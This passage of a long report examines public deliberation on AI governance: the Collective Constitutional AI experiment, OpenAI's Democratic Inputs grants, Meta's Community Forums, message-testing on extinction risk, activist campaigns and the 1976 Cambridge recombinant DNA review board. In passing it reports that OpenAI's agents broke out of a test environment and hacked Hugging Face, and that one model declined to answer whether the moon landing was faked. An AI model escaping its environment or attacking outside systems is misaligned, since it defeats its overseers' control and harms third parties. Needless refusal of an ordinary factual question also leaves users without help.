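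For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The team kept only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because pilot participants without that background had written confused or irrelevant statements. This screening made the exercise work, but it also removed many of the people who find AI most remote from their lives.

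Participants used Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements written by other participants. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each statement, and could add their own after voting on 30. The organisers supplied 21 statements. Participants wrote 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The published average of 34 seems to be the number of votes per statement.) At ten seconds a vote, each person would have spent six to seven minutes voting. Participants did not hear from experts or talk to one another, so the exercise had little in common with the Belgian panel's deliberation.

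The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful or beyond what the training method could achieve, which left 275. It removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a list of principles cannot give a model a way to report anything.

To choose among the rest, the team looked for statements that people with different outlooks could all accept. Polis sorts participants into groups by how they vote, and here there were two. Each statement's score is the share of the first group expected to agree, multiplied by the share of the second. Suppose one group holds 80% of the participants and the other 20%. A statement that 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller group support has 86% support overall but scores only 0.475 (0.95 × 0.5). A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74.

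The team had no principled reason for choosing a particular cut-off. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 separate ideas, so the team went down the ranking of public statements until it had 95 as well. That put the cut-off at 0.723, which only the second of these imaginary statements would have passed.

The method protects minorities from being outvoted, but it also discards statements that people disagree about. Participants proposed that AI should put the common good above individual rights, and also that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare, but neither statement made the final list. The model would still have to handle conversations in which these values conflict, without public guidance on how to do so.

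Finally, the team merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In training, a model produces two answers to the same prompt, a second model picks the one that better fits an instruction, and the first model learns to give more answers like it. About half of the concepts in the public list also appeared in Anthropic's list. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than bad.

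Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in which list they used.

| Test | Public list | Anthropic's list |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |
| Social bias, nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

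The ratings work like those in chess, so a 22-point gap means people preferred the higher-rated model about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues describe the gap in harmlessness as barely statistically significant. Anthropic's blog post, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports no significant difference and calls a small reduction in bias the one clear result. The models also behaved differently in conversation. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public list explained why scientists think it was real, while the other declined to answer.

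These results show that a model trained on the public's list of principles can work, which was not obvious beforehand, but they don't show that the public's involvement made the model better. Anthropic's own staff might have reduced bias as much by adding a few lines about disability and impartiality. None of the tests measured how closely either model followed its principles. Anthropic also thought it had probably made a mistake by training both models on the same prompts, some of which were unrelated to what the public had asked for.

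Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it replaced the whole constitution. It sought feedback on the new version from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but mentioned no public process in its announcement. In August 2026 Landemore complained in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team had once again written the rules for a model used by tens of millions of people. She argued that Anthropic had proved public input could work and lacked only the will to use it.

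The old constitution was a list of separate principles, so the team could swap in a list from the public. The new one is a long explanation of how Claude should weigh its aims and why, which can't be assembled from Polis statements that scored above 0.723. That is a reason to consult the public in a different way, but hardly a reason to stop consulting it. For example, the new constitution prioritizes not undermining human oversight over acting ethically when the two seem to conflict. Whether an AI system should defer to its overseers even when it believes they are wrong is a value judgement that a panel could usefully spend a weekend discussing.

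A commons think tank would not need an invitation, because Anthropic released the text for anyone to use and hopes that an outside community will form to criticise such documents.

### OpenAI's grants and the Recursive Public

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme of 2023 funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to try out ways of asking the public how AI should behave. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* presents the programme as a search for new democratic processes.

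One grant went to the Recursive Public, a joint project of the British think tank Chatham House, the AI Objectives Institute and vTaiwan, a Taiwanese volunteer community that has brought online deliberation into the country's lawmaking. The project recruited an international group of 528, a youth group of 327 and a Taiwanese group of 212, mainly through newsletters, social media and existing contacts (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023, *Recursive Public*). More than 700 of them took part in the online consultations, and about 40 people in Taiwan also met face to face.

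Participants selected themselves, so this is the panel most like an open-membership group, and it had the weaknesses one would expect. In the international group, 52% worked in or around AI, so at least half would not count as non-experts here. About 65% were men and 52% lived in Britain, although members came from 52 countries.

The team gave the international group unusual freedom by asking it to decide what AI governance should deal with. Members voted in Polis on 389 statements, and at least 70% of voters agreed on 307 of them. They wanted public education, rules on AI's energy use, and openness about where AI is used. They favoured a permanent international forum on AI but rejected a world AI agency and any plan to bring AI development under a single company or state body.

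The consensus is weaker than it appears. The six statements that Devine and colleagues picked out as examples each drew between 46 and 87 votes for or against, in a group of 528. Agreement also fell when the questions became harder. The youth group considered whether AI should give different answers in different cultures on subjects such as women's rights, and reached 70% agreement on only two of 51 statements. On a similar question, the Taiwanese group reached that level on 43 of 75. Because the groups had different members as well as different questions, the drop can't be attributed to the harder questions alone.

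Some of the youth group's votes conflict. Its members voted 144 to 106 that AI tools in very religious countries should reflect those countries' traditions, but they rejected different answers on women's rights in different countries by 207 to 55. Many people presumably liked the idea of respecting local culture until they saw an example of what it could mean. A lay group can guard against this by testing each principle on a case before voting on it.

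Devine and colleagues gave the results to OpenAI and told the company that the pilot lacked a link to an actual decision, whereas vTaiwan's discussions in Taiwan normally lead to a decision in parliament. The team proposed a follow-up in which a few communities would help make one concrete decision at a company. Landemore, who advised the programme, says that it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support".

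### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has held the largest discussions between actual people. Its first Community Forum, in 2022, brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups to discuss harassment in the company's virtual reality products. Meta worked with the Behavioral Insights Team and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on the forum. Two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, dealt with generative AI. In each, more than 1,000 people from the West and the Global South discussed questions such as how open chatbots should be with users, how chatbots should handle cultural differences and how long companies should keep people's data.

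These topics are close to decisions that product managers make every week, so a company could use the answers quickly, but they leave out larger decisions, such as which models to build. Landemore praises the forums for showing that deliberation can work at scale, but describes them as one-off pilots that measured sentiment, and wants Meta to turn them into a permanent institution.

### What recurs and what is missing

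People in very different settings wanted some of the same things. The British and Belgian panels both asked for public education about AI, help for workers and a continuing role for citizens, and both spoke of leaving no one behind. The Americans who wrote rules for a chatbot also wanted access for people with disabilities, and the Recursive Public's members wanted everyone to share in AI's benefits. Nearly all the groups called for transparency.

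Some of this agreement exists because the recommendations were general. Few people will vote against transparency until they learn what it would cost and who would have to provide it. The panels disagreed when they became more specific. The British panel wanted a global governing body, which the Recursive Public's international group voted down. The Belgians hoped for global agreements but feared that these might slow Europe's own AI development and help its rivals. They met in Brussels and had heard a great deal about European competitiveness, which probably made them quicker to notice this trade-off than a group in London.

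Extinction and loss of control hardly appear in the headline results, even where members had some freedom over the agenda.

| Panel | Members' freedom over the agenda | Result closest to loss of control or extinction |
|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI | Free to recommend anything after four days of events | A global governing body; a flight recorder for AI models |
| Belgian panel | Chose sub-themes under questions about developing AI | Humans must stay responsible for decisions in medicine and war |
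| Anthropic experiment | Could propose any rule for a chatbot's behaviour | A principle against injuring people or letting them come to harm |
| Recursive Public, international group | Asked to set the priorities | Worry about an arms race between countries |

The Belgian panel came closest in spirit to the proposed think tank. Its report opens with a member's poem comparing AI with TNT and the splitting of the atom. In their message on war, members insisted that people must be held responsible for what machines do, but also suggested that an AI system, having no emotions, might sometimes choose to stay out of a conflict that humans would enter. Someone worried about loss of control would ask what goals the system was pursuing and whether anyone could verify them.

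The panels add little support to the view that ordinary people don't care about extinction. The 2025 poll, in which extinction ranked last among people's worries about AI, fits that view, but most of the panels gave the subject no real chance to come up. The Belgian organisers deliberately left out how AI works, on the grounds that citizens' expertise is social and human. Yet the argument that people could lose control of AI depends largely on how it works, in particular on the fact that developers train these systems without being able to specify exactly what they will learn. Participants in the Anthropic experiment considered how a chatbot should answer people, not whether anyone should build a more powerful one.

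Half of The Recursive Public's international group worked in or around AI, and the team had advertised in a newsletter for effective altruists in London. Some members raised AGI, mostly to argue that a single body should control its development. But the team's map of priorities included only statements on which at least 75% of voters gave the same answer, which cut the total from 389 to 250. A claim that AI might kill everyone would not have appeared on the map if it had split the group evenly, however strongly its supporters felt.

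None of these panels was assigned catastrophic risk as its subject. To find out what lay people think of it, somebody would have to give a panel a balanced briefing and several days to consider the question, then publish where its members disagreed as well as where they agreed. A commons think tank would be well placed to do that.

### The charge of borrowed legitimacy

Petit and Oleart use "citizenwashing" to mean involving a supposedly representative group of people in a decision while ruling out any serious use of what they say. The organiser can then claim public support without conceding anything. Their cases are panels run by public institutions, but the worry applies at least as well to companies, because voters can remove a government that ignores them, while a chatbot's users can only stop using it.

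The companies' exercises are open to the charge in one clear respect, because each company, or the team it paid, limited the subjects to ones that suited a consultation. A thousand people could tell Anthropic that its chatbot should be friendly and impartial, but not that the company should slow down or share its profits with people who lose their jobs. OpenAI's grants produced ten prototypes, one of which, the Recursive Public, gave participants no decision to influence. A company that cited such an exercise as proof that the public had a say in its technology would be claiming far more public influence than it had allowed.

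However, the Anthropic experiment's organisers published their data, their code and a long list of their judgement calls, including some they regretted. They called the findings preliminary. They also disclosed that early models had apologised for being harmful when people typed "hey". A company that only wanted praise would have had little reason to reveal this. The exercise also had a small effect, since one of its dozens of principles reached a product that people used.

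Landemore makes a more ambitious case for working with companies. She expects governments to move too slowly, and the largest AI firms can each reach around a billion people a month, so she wants these firms to begin a worldwide consultation at once. Slower deliberation between people would follow, then citizens' assemblies, which could replace the early results. She admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women and later generations corrected the exclusion.

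Landemore's comparison with women's suffrage supports her case less than she suggests. Women won the vote after long campaigns aimed at states that already claimed to govern in the people's name. Users of an AI product have no comparable claim on the company that makes it, and the company could end the consultation after the first stage. Landemore partly concedes this by asking governments to provide funding and commit to act, and the United Nations to ensure that the firms that started the process don't end up owning it.

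It seems fairest to judge each exercise by what its sponsor says about it. The Anthropic experiment and the Recursive Public were useful and honest research into how to ask the public about AI, but they are very weak evidence that the public has consented to anything. A lay group invited by an AI company could ask which decision is still open, what the company will do if it dislikes the group's answer, and whether members may publish their own account. If the company can't name an open decision, the exercise is probably market research.

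### How close any of them came to a self-organised group

Citizens started none of these panels. The Recursive Public came closest, because vTaiwan is a community of volunteers and anyone interested could join the international group. But professional researchers designed the pilot, and OpenAI paid for it. In Manchester, residents could sign up at a roadshow and then question companies directly, although the university provided the training and found the companies.

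Tennison and Davies, who have convened a panel themselves, think that much of the future work belongs to groups that already exist, such as trade unions, school governing boards and patients' associations. They argue that decisions about AI depend heavily on the setting. People may welcome a chatbot that fixes their broadband but object to one that replaces mental health care, and those affected are best placed to tell the difference. Unlike a panel that disbands after its last weekend, such groups can also collect their own data to challenge official figures and press their case when the organisation using the AI refuses to listen.

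## Spreading awareness beyond the group

The panels on AI had ministries, universities or companies to publicise their results, but a self-organised group has to find its own audience. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from pollsters and from campaigners testing messages. It shows more about what gets people to sign a petition than about how a study group could keep them informed.

### Three meanings of awareness

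"Awareness" of a risk can mean having heard of it, having an opinion about it, or considering it important compared with other issues, which is called salience. In the tenants' example, a reader might learn from the group's report that chatbots sometimes give harmful advice about eviction, and then decide that the library should warn people. The issue is salient to her only if she would raise it with a councillor before the rent or the damp.

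Few people seem to think of AI when they think of extinction. Rethink Priorities' *British public perception of existential risks* (2024) reports a survey in which British adults listed, without prompting, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. About 9% named AI, against 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and similar weapons. Someone could know the argument about AI well and still put it fourth, so the survey is an imperfect measure of awareness. Minderoo (2026), an Australian foundation, found that only 9% of Australians had heard of their country's AI Safety Institute or National AI Plan. Once they had read a short description, most thought these could be effective, so a body that informs people could clearly help here.

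Public opinion needs less work, because many people already worry about AI and want it regulated. According to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, the share of British adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* describes another poll by the same university, in which two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) reports that majorities in all 11 countries surveyed in 2024 supported an independent regulator.

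In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI was less salient than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) states that AI rose in salience among American voters more than any other issue in 2025. Both can be true if AI started from a very low position.

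The American elections of November 2026 were a better test. In CBS News exit polls (2026), the economy was voters' top issue, followed by democracy. Yet according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), over half of voters said that AI data centres were a major factor in their choice, and large majorities opposed having one built nearby. The two results do not conflict, because people are more likely to call data centres important when a question names them. According to Transformer's post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

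People can also worry about a data centre without worrying about losing control of AI. Voters who thought AI did more harm than good were more likely to oppose data centres, but many people object to them because of their water use or their effect on electricity bills. A group that wanted to know whether its own subject had become important to the public would have to ask people about it directly.

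*Feel powerless about AI risk?*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that works on AI risk, argues that large majorities already want more careful AI development but the issue lacks salience, and that politicians would act if they thought voters cared enough. If that is right, another report showing that AI is risky would change little by itself. But a think tank's duty is to inform people. Persuading them to rank an issue above others is closer to campaigning, which can call for different messages.

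### Which messages move people

Two experiments have compared the harms of AI as reasons to act, and extinction came last in both.

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches social movements, published a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. The trial was preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed their analysis before they saw the data. Each harm's score reflects how willing people were to act after reading about it. Environmental harms scored 100 and extinction scored 14.

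The 14 is an index score, not a percentage of people. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the lab scaled the index to the most mobilising harm. If so, the scores rank the harms but don't show how many people each would mobilise. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured some action as well as intentions.

The lab's proposal on the funding site Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, called for eight groups of readers. If the trial kept to that number, each group had about 430 people, and a difference of less than six percentage points in petition signing between two groups could easily be chance. The difference between first and last place is probably real, but the order in the middle may be due to chance.

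Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages drawn at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling.

| Harm | Score in the British trial | Rank among six themes in the American survey |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 100 | Not tested |
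| Jobs | 58 | 1st |
| Children | Not tested | 2nd |
| Relationships | 38 | Not tested |
| Extinction | 14 | 6th |

Forced choices stop people from calling everything important, but they produce only a ranking. One of the 18 messages had to finish last, whether all of them would have persuaded someone to write to Congress or none would have. Three messages per theme is also a small sample of what could be said. Mental health did badly largely because of one line about an AI therapist. Excluding that line, people picked the theme's messages as best about as often as worst. Better-written messages might also have helped the extinction theme, although it did poorly in nearly every demographic group.

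The two studies have conflicting results on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues offer a possible reason from their focus groups, where people cared a great deal about losing work but often saw retraining as their own responsibility, so they rarely connected the worry with politics. A survey that asks which message is most compelling would reflect that worry, but a trial that measures willingness to act would also reflect people's resignation.

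Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about extinction did so badly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Their survey tested none of these explanations. However, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, so mass death alone seems not to be the obstacle. Unfamiliarity may be part of it, since people have seen pictures of Hiroshima but have never seen an AI system take over.

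The paper makes a similar point about *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. Its viewers lived at a time when people remembered bombed cities. If a message's effect depends on familiarity, the extinction message could become more effective as AI incidents accumulate, and experiments from 2025 and early 2026 may already be out of date.

A study group should not base its conclusions on these results. If its members investigate loss of control and find the danger serious, they should report that, even if data centres test better as a topic. They can use the results to choose examples, for instance by opening with an incident that has already happened and then explaining what might follow.

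### The case for saying it plainly

ControlAI, a campaign organisation, has a plan for preventing extinction from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Gabriel Alfour, who started the plan, argues in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that most people and politicians have never heard the argument that superintelligence could cause extinction, so the shortage is of information rather than persuasion. Experts had warned ControlAI against raising extinction with politicians and advised it to discuss current issues instead. ControlAI ignored them, and in little more than a year it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 backed its campaign for binding regulation.

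Roughly three in four of the politicians ControlAI briefed lent their names, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people cannot bear the subject. But these politicians had already agreed to a meeting, and lending a name requires little of them. ControlAI also did not brief a comparison group on jobs or children instead. The result refutes the claim that extinction cannot be mentioned in Parliament, but it is weaker evidence about the public.

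A former organiser at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, reached a similar conclusion after failed outreach. The organiser had expected people who joined over other harms to become concerned about extinction later, much as some people become vegan for the climate and then start to care about animals. PauseAI got its material into a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI, who seemed a good audience to start with, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The organiser now thinks extinction should be at the front of everything PauseAI does.

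This is one person's account of one organisation, and there are other explanations. Artists who want payment for their work may not want a pause in AI research, and they may have sensed that PauseAI was mainly interested in something else. Still, the account shows a gap in the message experiments, because a person who finds a message about jobs compelling may not want to join a group whose members mostly worry about something else.

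Events in September 2026 also support speaking plainly. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups had doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face. They jumped to 681 in the week that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. The increase can't be credited to the message alone, because the warning came from an insider who had given up a job, and it filled the news. Sign-ups also don't measure how many people a warning put off.

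People who favour focusing on AI's everyday harms often compare two campaigns. About 300 people joined a London march in early 2026 that PauseAI helped to organise, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures. The comparison is weak evidence because signing a petition takes much less time than marching.

Trippenbach and colleagues note that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through years of open letters and summits, and conclude that the message does not work. Alfour could take the same low numbers as evidence that the message never reached the public.

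### What would settle it

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would first ask people to explain, in their own words, why some experts fear that AI could cause extinction. The answers would help distinguish people who had never heard the argument from those who had heard it but were not concerned. Researchers would then randomly assign people to spend ten minutes reading about extinction risk from AI, AI's effect on jobs, or an unrelated topic. A month later, they would check what people remembered, ask them to name the country's most important problems, and count how many had written to a politician or joined a group.

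If Alfour is right, people new to the argument should act noticeably more often after reading it than people who read something unrelated. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, readers will understand the argument but do nothing, while the jobs group will act.

Existing studies cover parts of this. In a pilot by Noah C. Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, people read about catastrophic risks for an average of three minutes, and 79% then reported more concern. This is weak support for the information view because the pilot had no comparison group and participants judged their own change of mind. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes a stronger experiment, in which over 1,500 workers did tasks for either a human or an AI manager. The experience hardly changed their views on AI in government decisions, whereas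 factual information changed them considerably. However, the experiment measured only opinions, on a subject much less strange than extinction.

A message can change people's opinions without changing what they do, or the reverse, so changes in opinion are a poor measure of changes in behaviour. In two preregistered experiments with 14,779 people, conversations with AI models raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers saw no evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated.

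Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* measured salience with a method that would also work with articles about AI. Its researchers randomly selected 100 news articles about disruptive protests, had 2,573 people read one each, and compared them with 649 who had read none. The readers considered the environment a more important issue.

The full experiment would be expensive for volunteers. Reliably detecting a rise in action from 25% to 30% would take about 1,250 people in each of the three groups. Social Change Lab budgeted $4 to $8 per participant, depending on how one reads its proposal, so 3,750 people would cost $15,000 to $30,000 before the follow-up. A lay group could more realistically write the texts, have a sceptic check them, and ask a university to run the test.

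In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. A group can therefore cover both with little fear that discussing extinction will make readers care less about immediate harms.

### Who carries the message

Research on American elections in the 1940s found that people voters knew influenced them more than the mass media did, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite later studies that found the same in other countries and online. Spreading awareness through personal contact suits a commons think tank, whose members have colleagues and neighbours to talk to but no press office. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that the movement should build "an army of surrogates who are regular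 people" and send them into their own communities.

80,000 Hours likewise puts talking to friends, family and colleagues first among the ways to help, since people judge what is reasonable partly by what those they trust believe. How people raise the subject may matter too. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that listeners react to a speaker's embarrassment, and take the danger more seriously when the speaker treats it as an ordinary, sensible concern. This is plausible, though tests of written messages cannot detect it. But a confident speaker will be just as convincing when wrong, so a study group has reason to prepare its members to answer questions and to say "we don't know".

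There seems to be no controlled trial of ordinary people talking to one another about AI risk. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* includes encouraging testimony from a maths teacher who helped to found PauseAI Australia and began contacting politicians in early 2025. The teacher, who had no connections, reports that direct personal contact works, partly because hardly anyone else was making it. An activist's own impression is especially likely to be too favourable, though the point about how few others were contacting politicians is a good one.

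Replacing one unfamiliar messenger with another may make little difference. In an online experiment on AI's environmental effects, it hardly mattered whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the information. Participants knew neither messenger, so the experiment doesn't show whether a nurse would persuade other nurses.

Climate Outreach, a British climate charity, surveyed 10,385 people and divided the population into seven segments by their values instead of by age or income. It studies what motivates each segment and whom its members trust, publishes the results as a free toolkit, and trains people to use them. A communications professional with more than ten years in climate work has proposed an equivalent for AI. It would ask the same seven segments about AI, map whom each one trusts, test messages, and draw background data from the Public Voices in AI survey of 3,513 British residents.

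Some of the audience research already exists. The Seismic Foundation sorted its respondents into twenty segments and identified five as concerned and likely to act. Stone (2026), in *The UK AI Compass*, found at least six ways of thinking about AI among 2,911 British adults. The proposal's author could find nobody training trusted non-experts, such as doctors and clergy, to reach people who are not looking for information about AI. The author expects modest shifts in opinion, from a few percentage points to a little over ten.

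A lay group could do a small part of this job. It should probably choose where to share each finding based on its subject, as the tenants' group would if it took its results to the library, the advice centre and the tenants' association. A union meeting is a natural place to discuss software that schedules shifts, and a professional body can send a finding about hospital letters to the nurses who might see a mistake. No profession or neighbourhood has a special stake in loss of control over AI. Churches and town meetings may suit that subject better, because people go there expecting to talk about matters that concern everyone.

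In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, supported a campaign in which online creators asked viewers to sign a statement calling for a global slowdown. The creators had more than 300 million subscribers between them, though many people presumably subscribe to several. A study group could hardly match that reach, but its members can stay after a meeting to answer questions, which a creator cannot easily do.

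A group can test its wording in any channel. Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Tell don't ask*, worked with the climate group Extinction Rebellion to test different appeals on over 350,000 Facebook users in three cities. Volunteers can do the same by printing two versions of an invitation and counting the replies to each, although with a few hundred leaflets only a very large difference would stand out from chance.

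### When a study body campaigns

Advice that helps a campaign can hurt a think tank. PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* tells volunteers to defer to experts, use simple language and show their emotions. Only the advice to use simple language suits a think tank well. A group that defers to the experts who agree with it has no judgement of its own, and a frightened presenter makes an audience wonder whether the group would have published a reassuring result.

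Some well-known people avoid campaigns for this reason. Fournes, who heads PauseAI Global, writes that people like Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, keep some distance from its advocacy to protect a middle-ground position. Fournes has an interest in explaining why more famous people do not support PauseAI. But if a scientist of Bengio's standing feels he needs that distance, an unknown group of citizens has more reason to keep it.

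A single spokesperson can also do a lot of damage. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words. In April 2026 police arrested a man for throwing a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat, and PauseAI had to condemn the attack even though it was not involved.

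Some groups mix the two roles openly. Pull the Plug, a British campaign founded in late 2025, wants legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI. The London march it organised with PauseAI ended in an "assembly", where participants discussed their fears in small groups and, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, disagreement was welcome. This is a good way to keep marchers talking to one another, but it provides very little evidence of what citizens think, because everyone in the room had just marched against AI companies.

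The usual remedy is to create separate arms for study and campaigning, each with its own name, officers and mailing list. The campaign should receive each report on the same day as the public, so that it cannot ask for changes. In a group of thirty, though, the same few energetic people would run both arms. It would be simpler to leave campaigning to the groups that already do it and let them quote the reports like anyone else. Climate Outreach's experience supports this. Bodies from the UN's climate panel to local councils have used its work, and some might have refused guidance from a campaign.

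A group's publicity also has to include dissent. A group may print a careful minority report and then leave it out of its press release. It could require every summary, talk and leaflet to give the vote and the dissenters' best reason, as in "nine of us would warn library users, but three thought the government's website was no better". The headline would be duller, but a sceptical reader would have some reason to trust the majority.

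The group needs rules on endorsements before anyone asks for one. It could refuse to support any candidate or party, and comment on a bill only to say whether it would do what a published report recommended. Members could campaign as private citizens without using the group's name, but officers would have to choose between campaigning and keeping their positions. To test whether an activity is acceptable, the group could ask whether it would have allowed the same activity if its study had reached the opposite conclusion.

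Rules cannot help if the sceptics have already left. One reader who replied to Transformer wrote that ordinary people who join AI safety organisations without accepting the gloomiest view are "made to feel crazy or ostracized". Another described newcomers who take the courses, volunteer and finally get hired, but are then treated as intellectually inferior. A group could survey its members anonymously each year on how likely they think a catastrophe is. If everyone who gave a low answer has left by the second year, the published dissent will soon stop too.

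### Party politics

*The AI safety movement needs normies* recommends a coalition with people who are angry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, on the grounds that these concerns could help get extinction onto the agenda. One reader replied that this risked making AI safety a left-wing cause. They argued that a purely left-wing movement would not move a right-wing administration, and that many Trump supporters would respond to the danger if someone put it in terms of their own priorities, such as the chance to improve one's life through work. Another reply was that spending by political action committees in contested primaries can lose the trust of potential allies, because people dislike undisclosed money in politics.

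A further reply attacked the coalition's logic, arguing that loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its overseers, is a different problem from unemployment rather than a more advanced stage of it. The objection matters more for a study body than for a campaign. Sherman speaks of taking "side roads" to reach the topic of extinction. A campaign can perhaps justify that, but a study body that invites parents to an evening about chatbots and children in order to talk about superintelligence has misled them, and they may not come back.

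The fear of polarisation has some basis in the 2026 results. Most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats, and Democratic candidates such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio made the issue central to their campaigns. However, most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their own area, though they still voted mainly for Republicans. In the 11-country survey, people on the left wanted stricter rules on AI than people on the right, but the effect on jobs shifted preferences across the political spectrum, and radical-right voters were as sensitive to it as anyone.

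AI is not yet a partisan issue in the way climate change became one in the United States, and a small group can avoid helping to make it one. It could record how its members voted and recruit from whichever side is missing. It could also have people with different politics present each report together, and ask a supporter of each main party to mark any sentence in the draft that sounds like the other party.

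## Whether public deliberation has changed technology policy

A group can inform its neighbours without officials taking notice, but if it also wants to affect decisions, it helps to know how often deliberation by ordinary people has done so. The panels on AI are too recent, and had too little connection to real decisions, to show this. Older cases on genetics, human enhancement, taxis and climate are more useful. Institutions convened all of these except vTaiwan, which volunteers ran at a minister's invitation.

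### A test of influence

Deliberation influences a decision if the decision would have been different without it. Suppose a citizens' panel recommends that a city stop using AI to rank applicants for social housing. The mayor might cite the panel in a speech, or the council might answer it by publishing its reasons for disagreeing. The city might also drop the software six months later because it had already decided not to renew the contract. The panel has had influence only if the city would otherwise have kept the software.

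Evidence that a panel changed policy is always indirect, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. It helps to know what officials planned beforehand, whether the decision contains anything they had been resisting, whether anyone had to change their behaviour, and what else happened at the time. A panel may also have influence without changing a plan, if its endorsement keeps the plan from being abandoned.

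### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

The best-documented case is from Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the combined DNA in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a modified microbe might escape and cause disease. In 1974 many agreed to postpone the riskiest experiments, and participants at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, worked out terms for resuming them.

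In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's biomedical research, issued guidelines based on those terms. The guidelines graded laboratories from P1 to P4, with P4 the most secure, and bacteria by how unlikely they were to survive outside the laboratory. EK2 was a grade for weakened strains.

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. Several of its biologists objected, as did Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, and a local newspaper put the dispute on its cover. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had fought Harvard for years, called public hearings. At the second, on 7 July 1976, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also voted to set up a review board.

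#### Members and evidence

The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter to the council, published in full in City of Cambridge (1976). He rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of scientists because scientists were the people who disagreed, and he thought few people who knew the subject had an open mind. He settled on residents "from different walks of life" and picked them himself.

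Sullivan named nine people. The health commissioner, who was to chair the board, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, as Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, report. That left four men and four women to decide:

- Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, who took over as chairman
- Cornelia Wheeler, a former city councillor
- William LeMessurier, a structural engineer
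- John Brusch, a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases
- Constance Hughes, a nurse and social worker
- Sister Mary Lucille Banach, secretary to a hospital's board of directors
- Mary Nicoloro, a member of a neighbourhood committee
- Sheldon Krimsky, who worked on urban and environmental policy at Tufts University

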